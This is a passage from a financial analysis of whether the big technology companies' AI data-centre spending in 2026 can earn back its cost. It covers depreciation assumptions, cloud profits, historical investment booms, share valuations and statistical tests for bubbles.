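Other assumptions change the answer considerably. S&P Global reports that about 60% of Alphabet's planned spending is for servers and 40% for data centres and networks. The third and fourth rows below apply that split to all four companies and assume that data centres and networks last 20 years, which is generous for networking equipment.

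| Assumption about $730 billion of assets | Needed each year |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts six years | $163bn |
| Everything lasts four years | $225bn |
| Servers last six years, the rest 20 | $130bn |
| Servers last four years, the rest 20 | $167bn |
| Everything lasts six years, but earnings fall 20% a year | $251bn in year one, $82bn in year six |

If a quarter of the spending is for other purposes, AI has to earn a quarter less. But these amounts cover only assets bought in 2026. If the companies spent $730 billion every year on assets that lasted six years, they would eventually need to cover six of these payments each year, or about $976 billion. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend much more in 2027, and Gerut puts Alphabet's spending that year at $300 billion.

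Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, set a similar test:

AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure/L + running costs + rK

Here L is the useful life of the equipment and K is the money invested. With $730 billion invested, a six-year life and a 9% return, the first and last terms are $122 billion and $66 billion, so revenue has to exceed running costs by $187 billion a year. This is higher than the $163 billion from the annuity formula because it charges a return on the full investment every year, as if the company had recovered none of it. If K falls each year as the equipment depreciates, the required amount drops from $187 billion in the first year to $133 billion in the sixth. Discounted at 9%, these declining amounts and the constant $163 billion a year both have a present value of $730 billion.

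Their formula also counts only the current year's capital expenditure, but a company that has been building for several years has to cover depreciation on all the equipment still in use.

### Comparison with revenue

If running costs take 30 cents of each dollar of AI revenue, customers would have to pay about $232 billion a year for six years, or $322 billion a year for four, to justify the spending of 2026 alone.

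In April 2026 Microsoft said its AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion a year, up 123% from a year earlier. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in $108 billion a year. Adding their revenue to the cloud companies' revenue would count some money twice, because both developers spend much of theirs on cloud computing.

The cloud businesses' recent growth is a better comparison. Quarterly revenue rose by $15.6 billion from a year earlier at Google Cloud and by $13.0 billion at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Azure's rose by about $10.8 billion to $33.2 billion, a figure Microsoft disclosed in dollars for the first time, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Together, these increases total about $157 billion a year.

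That is about two-thirds of the $232 billion in the six-year case. It includes ordinary cloud growth and Google's sales of its own chips, but leaves out any gains in advertising and office software. Many of the assets bought in 2026 were not yet in use. So the spending has not paid for itself, but it could if cloud revenue keeps growing at this pace and prices hold.

### The case for high returns

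Profits support the optimistic case better than revenue does. In the third quarter of 2026, operating profit was $7.5 billion higher than a year earlier at Google Cloud and $6.4 billion higher at AWS. Together, these increases come to about $56 billion at a yearly rate, after depreciation. Alphabet and Amazon spent about $301 billion on capital expenditure in the twelve months to June. If that spending produced the whole increase, it returned 18% before tax, or about 15% after a 20% tax, well above a 9% discount rate.

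This estimate is too low in one respect, because the $301 billion includes warehouses, satellites and computers for Google Search, which add nothing to cloud profits. It also includes replacements for old equipment.

Demand still exceeds supply. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers were taking AI chips almost as fast as Amazon could install them. Google Cloud's backlog reached $514 billion in June, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of Google's call with investors. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 from $175 billion to about $170 billion, but its finance chief linked the quarter's lower spending to late deliveries by suppliers, as Chittum reports.

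Jassy expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would raise it from $184 billion a year now to about $361 billion by late 2028. At its present margin of 39%, AWS would then earn about $68 billion a year more than it does now. If Amazon spent $220 billion in 2026 and a hypothetical $300 billion in 2027, the extra annual profit before tax would be 13% of that two-year investment. AWS could earn more if its own chips replaced some of Nvidia's. According to another Chinese report, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), Amazon says customers using its in-house chips saved more than $2 billion in one quarter.

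Negative free cash flow can also be temporary. Amazon's was negative in 2022, after the company had doubled its warehouse network during the pandemic. A year later, once Amazon had slowed construction, it reached $36.8 billion. Cash from Amazon's operations rose 29% in the year to September 2026, so a pause in building would leave it with a large surplus. In *Why investors should prioritize durable growth when the market does not*, Greene (2026), a portfolio manager at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, expects customers who build AI into their work to stay with their cloud provider for years, which would make the spending look better over a longer period.

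Today's profits come from a shortage of capacity, which weakens this case. At a 39% margin, AWS keeps $39 of every $100 of sales. If new capacity forced prices down by 20% while volumes and costs stayed the same, it would keep $19 of every $80, and its profit would halve. Lower prices would probably attract more customers, but AWS would need more equipment to serve them. The estimate may also be too favourable because some of the extra profit came from older data centres, and unfinished ones don't yet reduce profit through depreciation. In addition, the developers behind much of the demand still depend partly on investors' money, some of it from the cloud companies themselves.

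Meta is a harder case because it sells little computing to others. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 26% and its costs rose 68%, so operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion (Meta (2026)). EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that advertising revenue also rose 26%, with 10% more advertisements and prices up 14%. AI may have helped with both, but so far the extra revenue has been smaller than the extra costs.

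### How long do AI chips stay useful?

Between 2020 and 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all lengthened the period over which they depreciate servers. Microsoft and Alphabet moved from four years to six. Alphabet's change reduced its depreciation by about $3.9 billion in 2023, so the charge fell that year even though the company kept building. Meta adopted five and a half years in 2025, but Amazon cut the life of some servers that year from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly.

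Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on experience, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still heavily used. CoreWeave similarly reported that when a contract for a large group of Nvidia's 2022-generation chips ended, it rented them out again at about 95% of the original price.

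A chip can stay busy and still earn less than its owner expected. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to run. Then a new chip comes out that does four times as much work for a total cost of $3 an hour, including its purchase price. Customers will now pay only 75 cents an hour for the old chip. It is still worth running, but after running costs it earns 45 cents an hour instead of $1.70. CoreWeave's old chips kept their price during a shortage of new ones, so their value after the shortage is less certain.

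One year's difference in the assumed life has a large effect on reported profit. If servers make up 60% of $730 billion, the yearly charge on this year's servers alone would be:

| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|
| Six years | $73bn |
| Five years | $88bn |
| Four years | $110bn |
| Three years | $146bn |

Shortening the assumed life of the servers from six years to five would reduce the companies' combined profit by about $15 billion a year, slightly more than Meta earned from its operations in the third quarter. Total depreciation and cash flow would not change. The choice affects profit most while spending is rising, because once spending levels off, the larger annual charge on each server is offset by having fewer servers still being depreciated. But if the chips stop generating revenue sooner, the owners lose money whatever life they assumed.

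Microsoft has become more exposed to the risk that AI spending won't pay for itself. About 75% of its latest capital expenditure went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社. But it can cut such spending faster than a company committed to new buildings. Alphabet may have less room to cut because its latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo).

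### Spending to prevent a loss

Wang and Chen describe cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, because a company that does not invest may lose customers to one that does. Such spending can be sensible even if it leaves shareholders poorer than they were before the threat appeared. The example below is in millions of dollars and assumes that profits stay flat forever and that the discount rate is 9%.

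| | Before the threat | Threat, no response | Threat, $300m invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested in the business | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| Yearly profit | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Return on invested capital | 30% | 20% | 19% |
| Value, minus new spending | 1,667 | 1,111 | 1,367 |

The company should invest. Spending $300 million saves it $50 million a year, a return of 17%, and leaves it worth $256 million more than if it did nothing. It is still worth $300 million less than before. Its return on invested capital also falls from 30% to 19%, so someone who looked only at that ratio would wrongly prefer doing nothing.

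Defensive spending can also destroy value. If the company would have lost only $20 million a year without the spending, the investment returns less than 7%, and shareholders would be better off accepting the loss. Outsiders can't check the size of the avoided loss in the accounts, because accounts only record losses that happened.

If 60% of the $200 billion Alphabet is spending this year goes on assets that last six years and the rest on assets that last 20, those assets have to earn roughly $36 billion a year. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, earns an operating profit of about $157 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. This year's spending would therefore pay for itself without new revenue if it prevented Google Services from losing about 23% of that profit. A loss of that size is plausible if people move to rival chatbots. But a second year of similar spending would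 have to protect a further 23%, so Alphabet cannot justify this level of spending for long by protecting existing profit alone.

### Railways and telecoms

Wang and Chen compare AI with earlier building booms and conclude from the railways that infrastructure can benefit society even when its investors overpay. Britain spent roughly 7% of its national income on railway construction in 1847. The network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to 6,000 in 1850, while railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value. Many lines competed for the same traffic. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that doing without railways in 1865 would have cost England and Wales between about 6% and 11% of national income, a measure of how much travellers and shippers gained.

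American telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but it was doubling about once a year. By 2001 less than 5% of the fibre was in use. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and a buyer later paid $250 million for a majority of the reorganised company. Bandwidth became very cheap, which helped video and cloud services grow. Google was among the buyers of unused fibre.

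Users gained in both cases because builders could not recover their costs by shutting the assets down. Once a line exists, its owner is better off accepting any price above the running cost than leaving it empty. If several owners compete, prices can fall far below the level needed to repay the investment. The same could happen to AI computing if supply catches up with demand.

The main funders are financially stronger this time. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can absorb a failed investment that would have bankrupted Global Crossing. Customers are also using the new capacity as soon as it opens, whereas most of the fibre went unused. Builders could still overestimate demand because, as Wang and Chen point out, customers may place duplicate orders during a shortage and cancel them later.

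AI equipment also wears out or becomes outdated much sooner than railways or cables, so mistakes in timing cost more. If customers arrive three years late and the equipment ages while idle, then at a 9% discount rate, a cable that would have earned a steady income for 25 years loses 26% of its value, while a chip with a six-year life loses 56%. Someone who bought cheap fibre in 2002 could still use it twenty years later. Whoever buys a failed AI data centre would get a lasting building and power connection, but would soon need to replace most of the chips. However, because chips have short lives, a glut could end within a few years if companies stopped buying new ones.

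## What do share prices assume about AI, and how have investors reacted?

Nobody will know for years whether the data centres built in 2026 will earn back their cost, but investors have to guess whenever they buy or sell shares. In 2026 they paid less for each dollar of profit they expected from large technology companies, even as analysts raised their profit forecasts.

### Current valuations

| Date | Microsoft | Alphabet | Meta | S&P 500 forward P/E |
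|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | $0.44tn, P/E 19 | $0.53tn, P/E 22 | $0.30tn, P/E 33 | 16 |
| End of 2019 | $1.20tn, 27 | $0.92tn, 24 | $0.59tn, 22 | 18 |
| End of 2022 | $1.79tn, 23 | $1.14tn, 17 | $0.31tn, 15 | 17 |
| End of 2024 | $3.13tn, 30 | $2.32tn, 21 | $1.48tn, 23 | 22 |
| Latest in 2026 | $3.02tn, 23 | $3.52tn, 24 | $1.65tn, 23 | 17.9 |

All P/Es are forward P/Es. Those up to 2024 are approximate and based on analysts' forecasts at the time. The latest company figures are rougher estimates based on operating profit over the last four reported quarters, with 20% deducted for tax and 15% growth assumed over the coming year.

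The latest prices also come from different dates. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) gives Microsoft's market value for March. Alphabet's shares closed at $283.82 on October 29 (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026), and Meta's were at $654.33 after its October results (FinancialContent, *Why Meta (META) shares are getting obliterated today*, 2026). The S&P 500 figure is from November 5.

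None of the three P/Es is high by the company's own standards, but all are well above the 14.7 that the worked example gave for a mature company. If investors decided that Alphabet would grow only 3% a year from now on, its share price would fall by about 40%, so Doctorow is right that these companies have a lot to lose if investors reclassify them as mature.

Analysts who expect faster earnings growth calculate lower forward price-to-earnings ratios. *Megatrend Folger* (2026), a German investor newsletter, reported in July that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had become cheaper than the broad American market. In Morgan Stanley data cited by 中财网 that month, the seven largest technology companies, including Tesla and Nvidia, still traded at a premium of about 10%, down from more than 30% for most of the decade.

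The decline deepened in the autumn. On November 5, technology shares had their worst day since the Covid crash of 2020, 财联社 reported, although an equal-weighted index of S&P 500 companies had reached a record the day before. The technology sector's forward P/E ended the day at 17.1, below the S&P 500's for the first time since 2017, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026). The sector includes Microsoft and Nvidia but not Alphabet, Amazon or Meta.

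### Higher profits or a higher P/E?

A share price equals profit per share multiplied by the P/E, so any gain comes from a rise in one or both. If companies use AI mainly as a story to support their share prices, the P/E should account for much of the gain. The table compares the latest prices with those at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. It uses operating profit over the previous four quarters because changes in the value of the companies' stakes in other businesses distort net profit.

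| | Share price | Profit per share | P/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | × 1.69 | × 1.73 | × 0.98 |
| Alphabet | × 3.22 | × 2.17 | × 1.48 |
| Meta | × 5.44 | × 2.83 | × 1.92 |

Profit growth explains all of Microsoft's share price gain. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the rise in P/E accounts for about a third of Alphabet's gain and nearly two-fifths of Meta's.

Those increases start from a low base, because technology shares fell sharply in 2022. Alphabet's and Meta's P/Es on this measure are close to their levels at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT: Alphabet's is 8% lower and Meta's about 5% higher. Microsoft's is about a third lower.

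Critics could still make a weaker argument, that AI may have kept the companies' P/Es from falling. Long-term American interest rates rose from about 1.5% at the end of 2021 to above 4%, which should have pushed P/Es down. The companies are also much larger now, and companies of that size have usually grown more slowly. Dividing the share price gains between profit growth and changes in P/Es can't rule this argument out. But the profits that account for most of the gains are real, and some of them came from selling AI.

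Falling P/Es limited share price gains across the market in 2026. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reports figures from Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, for the year to October 21. Expected earnings rose 31% but the forward P/E fell 13.5%, so the S&P 500 rose 13.3% (1.31 × 0.865 ≈ 1.133). The Irish Times' *Big tech is getting bigger, but its valuations are shrinking* (2026) described the same pattern at the largest technology companies in August.

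### What growth does Alphabet's price assume?

The valuation model from the worked example can also run backwards, from a price to the growth that would justify it. For Alphabet at $283.82 a share, the inputs are:

- a market value of about $3.52 trillion
- after-tax operating profit of $144 billion over the coming year, up 15% from about $126 billion over the last four quarters
- a forward P/E of 24.4, which is the first figure divided by the second
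- a 9% discount rate, a 25% return on new investment, and growth of 3% a year after the tenth year.

To justify the price, profit would then have to grow about 13% a year for ten years, to roughly $434 billion in the tenth. Just under a quarter of the large companies studied by Chan and colleagues increased earnings per share by 13.5% a year for a decade, and nearly all of those started from a far smaller base.

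The answer depends heavily on two inputs that nobody can observe.

| Discount rate | Return on new investment | Growth needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 25% | 9% a year |
| 9% | 25% | 13% a year |
| 10% | 25% | 17% a year |
| 9% | 15% | 19% a year |

An investor who is content with 8% a year can think the price modest while one who wants 10% thinks it reckless, even if they agree about AI. The last row, in which Alphabet's new investment earns 15% instead of 25%, may matter more. The cloud businesses' recent profits implied a 15% return on Alphabet's and Amazon's combined spending. At that return, Alphabet has to reinvest more than it earns during the years of fast growth, and it needs to grow much faster to justify the same price.

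Subtracting Alphabet's $240 billion stake in Anthropic lowers the required growth in the 9% case to a little under 12%.

In the model, the closing price of about $325 on October 28 implied growth of about 15.5% a year. Cutting that to 13%, with nothing else changed, would have lowered the price by about as much as it fell on October 29. A fairly small revision can therefore cause a fall of half a trillion dollars, although investors may also have lowered their forecasts for next year or asked for a higher return.

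### Why the P/E flatters a company that is building

Depreciation lags spending, so when a company is building quickly, its profit reflects the smaller purchases of earlier years. This makes its P/E look lower than it will when depreciation catches up.

Alphabet is now spending at a rate of about $205 billion a year. If 60% of that buys servers that last six years and the rest buys assets that last 20, one year of spending adds about $25 billion to yearly depreciation. If the new assets earned only enough to cover their running costs, operating profit would fall from $157 billion to $132 billion, and the P/E on past earnings would rise from 28 to 33 with no change in the share price. A forward P/E includes only the part of the fall in profit that occurs within the next year.

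Free cash flow has the opposite fault because it deducts the full cost of data centres immediately. Alphabet's shares therefore look extremely expensive in a quarter with negative free cash flow, even if the data centres prove to be excellent investments. With either measure, investors still need to estimate what the new assets will earn.

The problem is larger for the market as a whole, because one company's spending adds to another's profit. When a cloud company buys $100 of chips from Nvidia, Nvidia makes about $56 of net profit. The buyer deducts about $17 of depreciation in the first year, or $13 after tax. Their combined profit therefore rises by about $43 before any customer has paid to use the chips. In each of the next five years, depreciation reduces their combined profit by $13 unless customers cover the charge. A building boom thus raises the earnings used to calculate the S&P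 500's P/E, which makes the index look cheaper.

Forward P/Es also depend on analysts forecasting profits accurately. Analysts raised their profit forecasts for technology companies by about 17% in the three months to late October, and Truist Wealth, an investment manager quoted by EconoTimes, called those estimates "the key risk". MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) warns that analysts tend to overestimate profits a year ahead. If forecasts are 10% too high, a forward P/E of 17.9 becomes 19.7 when calculated with actual profits.

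### Do investors reward AI spending?

If investors rewarded AI spending for its own sake, shares should rise when companies announce more of it. The table lists eight share-price reactions to quarterly results. The October 2026 figures for Microsoft and Amazon are from after-hours trading.

| Results | Share price | News about spending | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, July 2025 | +11% | Another large increase planned for 2026 | Revenue well above forecasts |
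| Meta, October 2025 | −11% | A "notably larger" increase in 2026 | $16 billion tax charge |
| Meta, January 2026 | +10% | Up to $135 billion in 2026, from $72 billion | Strong sales forecast |
| Microsoft, January 2026 | −10% | Record quarterly spending | Azure growth slowed slightly |
| Meta, October 2026 | about −6% | Spending nearly doubled from a year earlier | Operating profit down 37% |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | about +4% | Less than analysts had predicted | Azure revenue up 48% |
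| Alphabet, October 2026 | −12.6% | A significant increase in 2027 | Search slowed, and revenue and earnings missed forecasts |
| Amazon, October 2026 | about −7% | 2026 forecast unchanged at $220 billion | Revenue and earnings missed forecasts |

Investors did not reward companies simply for spending more. Meta announced big spending increases three times in seven months, and its shares rose twice and fell once. In January 2026, Meta and Microsoft both reported heavy spending on the same evening, and the next day their shares moved about 10% in opposite directions.

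Sales and profits compared with forecasts explain the pattern better. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled, but Search fell short of forecasts. Chittum calls October 29 the worst trading day in the company's history, and estimates of the loss during the day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion. Amazon's advertising sales and its profit outlook for the holiday quarter also missed forecasts. Investors seem to accept large AI budgets while the older businesses do well, but worry about them when those businesses weaken.

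Meta's October fall is harder to interpret. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes part of the pressure on profit to billions of dollars in settlements, which were unrelated to AI. When FinancialContent quoted Meta down 6.2%, Amazon and Nvidia were down about 4% and AMD, another chipmaker, nearly 8%, so much of the fall may not have been specific to Meta.

Managers' responses to investors are more direct evidence of their motives. A company that adopted AI to protect its share price should cut back when investors object. Meta's shares fell 11% in October 2025 after it warned of higher spending, but three months later it announced a budget almost twice the previous year's. That decision is more consistent with seeing a good opportunity or fearing the loss of users than with catering to investors. Zuckerberg's control of Meta's votes makes it easier for him to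 ignore investors, so Microsoft would be a better test. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast slightly in October, but it blamed late deliveries, and its shares had just risen.

Eight events can't settle the question, however. Each release contains dozens of pieces of news, and prices respond only to the part that investors did not expect. If a company's shares fall after it announces $200 billion of spending, investors may have hoped for $180 billion or for $220 billion. If shares typically move by 7 percentage points on results days for all sorts of reasons, the average of eight reactions also has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Detecting an average effect of 2 points would take about 50 events. No one knows how investors would have reacted if Alphabet had announced that it was giving up on AI. Its managers may believe the shares would have fallen further, in which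 case spending could be their way of protecting the share price, even on a day when it drops.

### How the release of ChatGPT changed share prices

ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 is a cleaner test of how investors react to AI than quarterly results are, because few investors expected it. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang used the release in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, first circulated in 2023. To estimate how much of each listed American company's work generative AI might affect, they used a language model to rate which tasks in each occupation the technology could help with, then combined those ratings with data on the company's jobs.

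The economists compared a portfolio of the most exposed companies with one of the least exposed. In the two weeks after the release, the most exposed portfolio returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day, or roughly 4 points over ten trading days. Reactions varied widely within industries, which suggests that investors were not simply buying any company that sounded technological.

The study measures what companies might gain by using AI in their own work, so it offers little evidence about the profits from selling AI. It also can't show whether investors were right. Exposure to AI looked like a benefit in 2022, but in early 2026 investors sold shares in software companies because AI agents might replace the companies' products.

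### How economists test for a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash does not justify. Wang and Chen write the price as P = F + B, where F is the value of the expected cash and B is the bubble. Even a rational investor may pay for B if someone will pay more for it later. To give investors their required return, B has to grow at the discount rate for as long as it lasts. At a discount rate of 9%, a $10 bubble must grow to $10.90 after one year and $23.67 after ten. If F grows more slowly than B, the bubble makes up a rising share of the price, and the price grows at an increasing rate.

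Statistical tests look for that acceleration. Sarkar and Wells use a version of this equation:

Price today = μ + δ × price yesterday + effect of recent changes + random shock

If δ is 1, the price moves randomly, and a high price does not lead to faster growth. If δ is above 1, each rise makes the next one larger. The test estimates δ from the early part of the data, then estimates it again as each day is added. By this test, a bubble starts when the number of days multiplied by (δ − 1) stays above a threshold for two months. After 1,000 days, δ has to exceed about 1.0007 to cross the threshold.

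Older tests for share price bubbles assume that the size of daily price movements stays constant, so they can wrongly classify a volatile period as a bubble. Sarkar and Wells use a test that allows the size of these movements to change. For 2022 to 2026, the older method found bubbles in the share prices of 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies, while theirs found bubbles in six.

| Company | Sarkar and Wells's dating of bubbles |
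|---|---|
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still under way when the data end |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Apple | None sustained |
| Meta | One short episode |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC (chipmaker) | From September 2025, still under way |
| Micron (memory chips) | From October 2025, still under way |
| Nasdaq index | None from 2020 to 2026 |

(Elsewhere they date Nvidia's episode from January to August 2024.)

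Alphabet's result came in a period when its cloud business was growing unusually fast. The test uses only prices, so it can't distinguish a bubble from a reasonable response to accelerating profits. The statistical evidence is also weak. Of the 12 companies, only Micron had a δ clearly above 1 once Sarkar and Wells allowed for the margin of error. They set the threshold for the start of a bubble so that about one share in ten would cross it by chance, which would mean one or two false alarms among the 12. The threshold for the end of a bubble is five times as high, so the method may mark a mild episode as over soon after it begins, which could explain why Meta's was so short.

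The method does detect the dot-com bubble, which it dates from April 1995 to September 2000. But the Nasdaq was a little over 800 in April 1995, and its low after the crash, in October 2002, was 1,114. An investor who sold at the first signal would have missed a sixfold rise and never had a chance to buy back at a lower price. A positive test is therefore a poor guide to whether today's price is too high.

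Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most danger in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They think profits provide more support for valuations at the largest listed companies. They also cite research by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, who found that a sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but does not predict low average returns, because some industries' shares keep rising.

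### Rising and falling prices without irrational investors

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that share prices can rise and fall in what looks like a bubble even if investors never make a mistake.

First, uncertainty about growth raises a share's value. At a 9% discount rate, a share that pays $1 next year is worth $16.67 if the payment is certain to grow 3% a year forever. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the share is worth either $12.50 or $25, an average of $18.75. Expected growth is 3% in both cases, but 5% growth would add $8.33 to the share's value, while 1% growth would subtract only $4.17.

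Second, the risk changes as the technology spreads. At first it affects a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning many shares. If the technology succeeds, the whole economy comes to depend on it, so investors can't avoid the risk and demand a higher return. In the example, raising the discount rate from 9% to 11% cuts the average value by 29%, to $13.33, even though investors are no less optimistic about the technology.

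In Pástor and Veronesi's model, this rise and fall appears only in technologies that the economy ends up adopting widely, and observers can recognise it only afterwards. They found patterns consistent with it in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares around 2000. The model is one possible explanation for 2026, when AI use and profit forecasts rose while P/Es fell. Fear of higher interest rates or doubts about the forecasts would also lower P/Es. Supporting the model's explanation would require evidence that AI shares had become more closely tied to the fortunes of the whole economy.

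Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran put more weight on investors' mistakes. In *The Big Market Delusion* (2020), they argue that a huge new market attracts many companies, and that investors in each one overestimate its chance of winning. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will be worth $1 trillion to a single winner. If each has an equal chance, each is worth $200 billion. If investors in each company believe its chance is 40%, each trades at $400 billion. Each price looks defensible on its own, but the five companies together are priced at $2 trillion, twice what the market can support.

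One way to check for this error is to add up the profits needed to justify share prices. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. To give its shareholders 9% a year, it would need to be worth about $2.7 trillion in five years. At a P/E of 20, that would require about $135 billion in yearly profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest quarter. Alphabet's share price implies that by the sixth year it will earn about $140 billion more a year than it does now. Both companies could earn this much if AI creates enough new business, and Alphabet would benefit from Anthropic's success through its stake. But the two compete for the same customers, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon expect to profit from those customers too.

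### Are shares still too expensive?

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing to fund AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and seemed to depend on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

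By other measures, the market looks ordinary. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) puts the index's forward P/E at 17.7 in early November, compared with averages of 19.1 over ten years and 17.6 over fifteen. The market could still be expensive, because a P/E can be normal while the earnings in it are unusually high. If AI spending fell sharply, the profits of chipmakers and builders would fall too, and the same share prices would be high relative to earnings.

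It was easier to argue at the start of the year that profits justified share prices. Jones (2026), in *The big question for 2026*, pointed out that the largest technology companies traded at an average of 26 times earnings, compared with 60 to 70 times for the Nasdaq in March 2000. Their profit margins averaged about 30%, nearly twice those of dot-com companies, and four of the five biggest AI spenders could pay for their plans from their own cash. The comparison of price-to-earnings ratios has since become more favourable, and these companies' valuations are far below the one from which Cisco took 25 years to recover. But the argument about cash has not held up, because Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter. Their shareholders now depend more on profits that the new data centres have yet to earn.
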